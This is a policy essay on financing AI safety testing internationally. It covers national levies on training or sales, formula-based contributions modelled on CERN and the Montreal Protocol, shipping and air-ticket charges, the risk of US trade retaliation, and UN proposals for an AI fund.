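An American levy would also protect people in countries that contribute nothing to it. British taxpayers already fund safety work that benefits other countries. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free, and developers and foreign institutes now run their own tests on it.

Samuelson's rule counts the benefits to everyone, but a government mostly counts the benefits to its own people. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million a year and is worth $300 million to the world. A country that receives half of the benefit gains $150 million, so it should pay for the programme even if nobody else helps. A country that receives a quarter gains $75 million and would lose money by paying alone. The five developers in the earlier example had the same problem, but a government could make them pay, whereas no government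 can make other countries pay.

Foreign customers may still bear some of the cost without knowing it. If the United States raised $400 million from its developers, the developers passed half of it on in higher prices, and 40 percent of their sales were abroad, foreign customers would pay $80 million and have no say in how the fund spent it.

### Charging where companies train or where they sell

Suppose a country called Arden wants a levy and another, Borland, doesn't. A developer based in Arden spends $2 billion a year on training there. It sells $10 billion of AI services, $4 billion to customers in Arden and $6 billion to those in Borland. Arden can raise $20 million from the developer in three ways.

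| Arden's charge | At first | Training moves to Borland | Head office moves too | Arden's customers also buy $1 billion through Borland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of training costs in Arden | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.2% of worldwide sales by companies based in Arden | $20 million | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% of sales to customers in Arden | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $15 million |

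The training charge is the easiest to avoid, because the developer can move the work without losing a customer. It also favours foreign competitors, since a company that had always trained in Borland could sell in Arden and pay nothing. The charge on local sales treats both companies alike, and the developer can avoid it completely only by giving up $4 billion of business. Arden still loses a little revenue when a large company there buys its AI services through an office in Borland, but it could limit this by basing the charge on where the users work.

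If Arden charged for training and Borland later charged for sales, the developer would pay twice towards testing the same model. The countries could avoid this by letting developers deduct what they had paid in one country from their bill in the other.

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for developers moving to places with lighter rules. Nobody has measured how much of this a safety levy would cause, but a charge as small as Arden's would probably cause little. For a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs about $88 million, so the price of power should matter more than the levy when developers choose a site. Europe's carbon market provides some indirect evidence. In 2022, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reported no sign that it had led multinational companies to shift emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.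 Carbon prices were low in those years and many factories received free permits, so the finding supports only the claim that companies seldom move to avoid small charges.

### National levies with shared spending

Countries could each collect their own levy and agree to divide the work. The obvious place to agree on this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,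 South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first good-practice guidance, on how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It has no power to tax and has handled little money. Around the time of its first meeting, in November 2024, governments and foundations announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

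Sharing the work could save far more than that. Suppose five institutes each test a new model for the same five dangers, at $2 million per danger. Together they spend $50 million, largely on repeating each other's tests. If each institute tested for one danger and shared its results, they would spend $10 million and could use the other $40 million to test more models.

But the institutes would have to share their results and trust each other's. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons or hacking. The most dangerous abilities are therefore the hardest to test jointly. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, which makes it an unreliable partner for now. Any member could also cut its budget and rely on the others. The network could discourage this by sharing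 unpublished results only with members that had done their share of the testing.

### Contributions by formula

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, gets most of its money from its member states. It divides its budget among them as a cost-recovery fee would, with each state's share proportional to its average national income over recent years. Germany pays about a fifth of the total, but every member has one vote on CERN's council. The United States has never been a member but contributed $531 million toward building the laboratory's largest machine. A country can therefore contribute to one project without accepting a permanent share of the budget.

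Several people have proposed a "CERN for AI". *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI*, a 2025 RAND paper, found that people use the phrase for five different concepts. A joint testing laboratory would need far less money than one that trained frontier models, and countries would probably agree to it more easily because it would not compete with their own companies.

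The Multilateral Fund was created under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries pay into it according to a version of the formula used to divide the UN's budget, and the fund covers the extra cost to developing countries of replacing the chemicals. If a factory needs $5 million of new equipment that will save it $1 million in running costs, the fund can pay $4 million. Governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need majorities of both developing and developed countries.

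Under the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States would pay 22 percent of a $400 million AI fund, or $88 million. China would pay $80 million and Britain $16 million, while the poorest countries could owe as little as $4,000 each. If the United States refused to join, the others would have to pay 28 percent more to keep the same budget. Each government could take its share from a national levy or from ordinary taxes, so the countries would not need to agree on a levy base.

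The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding expensive. An AI agreement could similarly bar unassessed models from its members' markets. But members would give up products their own businesses wanted, and developers' home governments might retaliate.

### A charge agreed between countries

In 2006 France began adding a charge to air tickets, initially from €1 for a short economy flight to €40 for a long business-class flight. The money helped start Unitaid, an international agency that widens access to treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Several other countries, including Chile and South Korea, adopted similar charges, while Britain supported Unitaid from its aid budget. Not every country had to agree, because each one charged flights leaving its own airports. The charge resembled Arden's charge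 on local sales in that an airline couldn't avoid it by moving its head office.

A national charge works less well for ships because an owner can register a vessel almost anywhere. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has therefore drafted a worldwide charge on ships that emit more greenhouse gas than a gradually falling limit allows. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The proceeds would pay for cleaner fuels, rewards for low-emission ships and help for developing countries, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026).

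In April 2025, countries voted 63 to 16 for the International Maritime Organization's draft Net-Zero Framework. When delegates met in October to adopt it, the United States threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported it. Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025) reports that the delegates voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to wait a year. He puts the expected income at up to $15 billion a year from 2030. A narrow vote to adopt the framework might not have lasted, because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) notes.

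The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop the plan entirely, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The draft survived a meeting that spring, but negotiators could not agree in November, and in December they postponed the decision again, to 2027. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that if they adopt the rules then, the charge could take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Saudi Arabia has suggested letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions. AI developers might ask for a similar right to spend a levy in their own laboratories, which would leave the shared fund with nothing.

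An AI charge would involve fewer governments at first. The IMO has 176 member states, whereas an agreement between the United States, China and the EU would cover nearly all frontier developers. But most of those developers are based in the United States, so a US refusal would damage an AI charge even more than it has damaged the shipping charge.

### Digital services taxes and retaliation

A national levy on AI companies' local sales would follow the model of the digital services tax. Since 2019, France has taxed certain digital revenue at 3 percent for companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). Most of the companies above those thresholds are American, and US administrations of both parties have called such taxes discriminatory.

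Canada passed a similar 3 percent tax in 2024, and its parliamentary budget office expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Three days earlier, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so the government had much more to lose than the tax could raise. But Trump ended the talks again in October over a Canadian advertisement criticising tariffs.

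The threats grew in June 2026, when Trump promised a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals. French legislators had proposed doubling their tax to 6 percent, and President Macron said France would not give in. More than a dozen countries had such taxes at the time, so American pressure has stopped some governments but not all.

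Trump may not be able to act as fast as he threatened. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes how the administration is replacing them under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. The administration began its investigations into factory overcapacity in March 2026, published findings and proposed tariffs in November, and will start hearings in January 2027. A country with a new AI levy might therefore have most of a year to negotiate.

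Calling the charge a safety fee would not protect it from US trade retaliation. In July, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation after the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking its competition rules for large platforms (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). The fine was not a tax, so his objection evidently covers more than digital services taxes. Even a small tariff could cost more than a levy would raise. An extra 1 percent on $50 billion of exports comes to $500 million, five times the cost of a $100 million testing body.

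Governments outside the United States could still make a levy harder to attack. They could charge domestic and foreign developers at the same rate, avoid a threshold that exempts a local company such as Mistral, and collect no more than the approved cost of testing. They could also point out that New York is introducing a fee on the same companies for a similar purpose. These arguments might persuade a trade court, but they may do little to persuade a president who objects to any foreign charge on American technology companies. A country that depends heavily on exports to the United States would be safer paying for tests from general taxation.

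### The UN's proposed fund and a new safety body

The UN has no levy on AI companies, and the fund it has discussed is mainly for building countries' AI capacity rather than safety infrastructure. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a Global Fund on AI in 2024. That September, member states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). His July 2025 report aimed to bring every country to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025).

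In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund, to be spent on skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. He called this less than 1 percent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). That is true of any company with more than $300 billion in revenue, but none has to pay. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund only as something he had called for. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so the proposal will need another advocate.

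The UN has made more progress on advice. A scientific panel of 40 experts published its preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first annual dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that month. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports the panel's warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the panel to the network of institutes. This would cost little and give countries outside the network some influence over what its members measure.

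In July 2026, China started a rival forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

Others want a body with more authority over safety. In September 2026, 22 countries signed a declaration that called for compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to consider an international organisation to oversee AI. Neither the United States nor China signed. President Alexander Stubb of Finland, one of the organisers, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. In October, around 400 scientists proposed a body to set containment standards for models with hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) from the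 Azerbaijani news agency Report.

The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on its member states for money, so an AI body built on the same model would too. The World Intellectual Property Organization relies less on its members because it gets more than 90 percent of its revenue from fees for international patent and trademark applications. An AI body could likewise charge developers for assessing their models. If it assessed 20 models a year at $5 million each, it would earn $100 million a year. But companies would pay only if large markets required certification, so the body's income would still depend on governments. Like the drug regulator, it would also have an incentive to please the companies that apply.

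### Whether AI safety is a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues conclude that AI safety consists of several layers of goods, and that some of the tools that provide it are neither free to share nor open to everyone. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition of a global public good well, because no country can keep the benefit to itself. But governments may keep a safety method secret if it would help a rival build more capable models.

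They sort the work by how countries' efforts combine, and this affects who should pay.

| Type | Example in AI | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot: one success is enough | A way to prove that a system is safe | A few rich countries or one large fund |
| Combined effort: every contribution adds something | Shared standards for assessing models | All countries, by formula |
| Weakest link: the least protected place sets the risk | Basic monitoring wherever companies build or run AI | Richer countries, through grants to poorer ones |

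Suppose three countries spend $10 million, $10 million and $1 million on guarding copies of the same dangerous model. A thief will try the third country, so spending another $5 million there protects everyone more than spending it in either of the others. In research, by contrast, ten small grants in ten countries may achieve less than one good laboratory. A single world fund for AI safety would therefore need separate budgets and rules for each kind of work.

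Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility can weaken the pressure on the few companies and governments that create most of the risk. This label may also lead developing countries to suspect that safety rules will slow their access to a useful technology. Climate treaties address a similar complaint through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones do more. If AI followed this principle, frontier developers and their home countries would pay for most of the testing.

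Countries without a frontier developer have little to charge except local sales, and a small country that demanded too much might lose access to a model. They also can't order a foreign company to hand over its training records. Their best source of influence may be knowledge that the developers lack. In 2025 members of the institutes' network tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Kenya could contribute to such tests with a small team of speakers and evaluators, and an international fund could pay their salaries.
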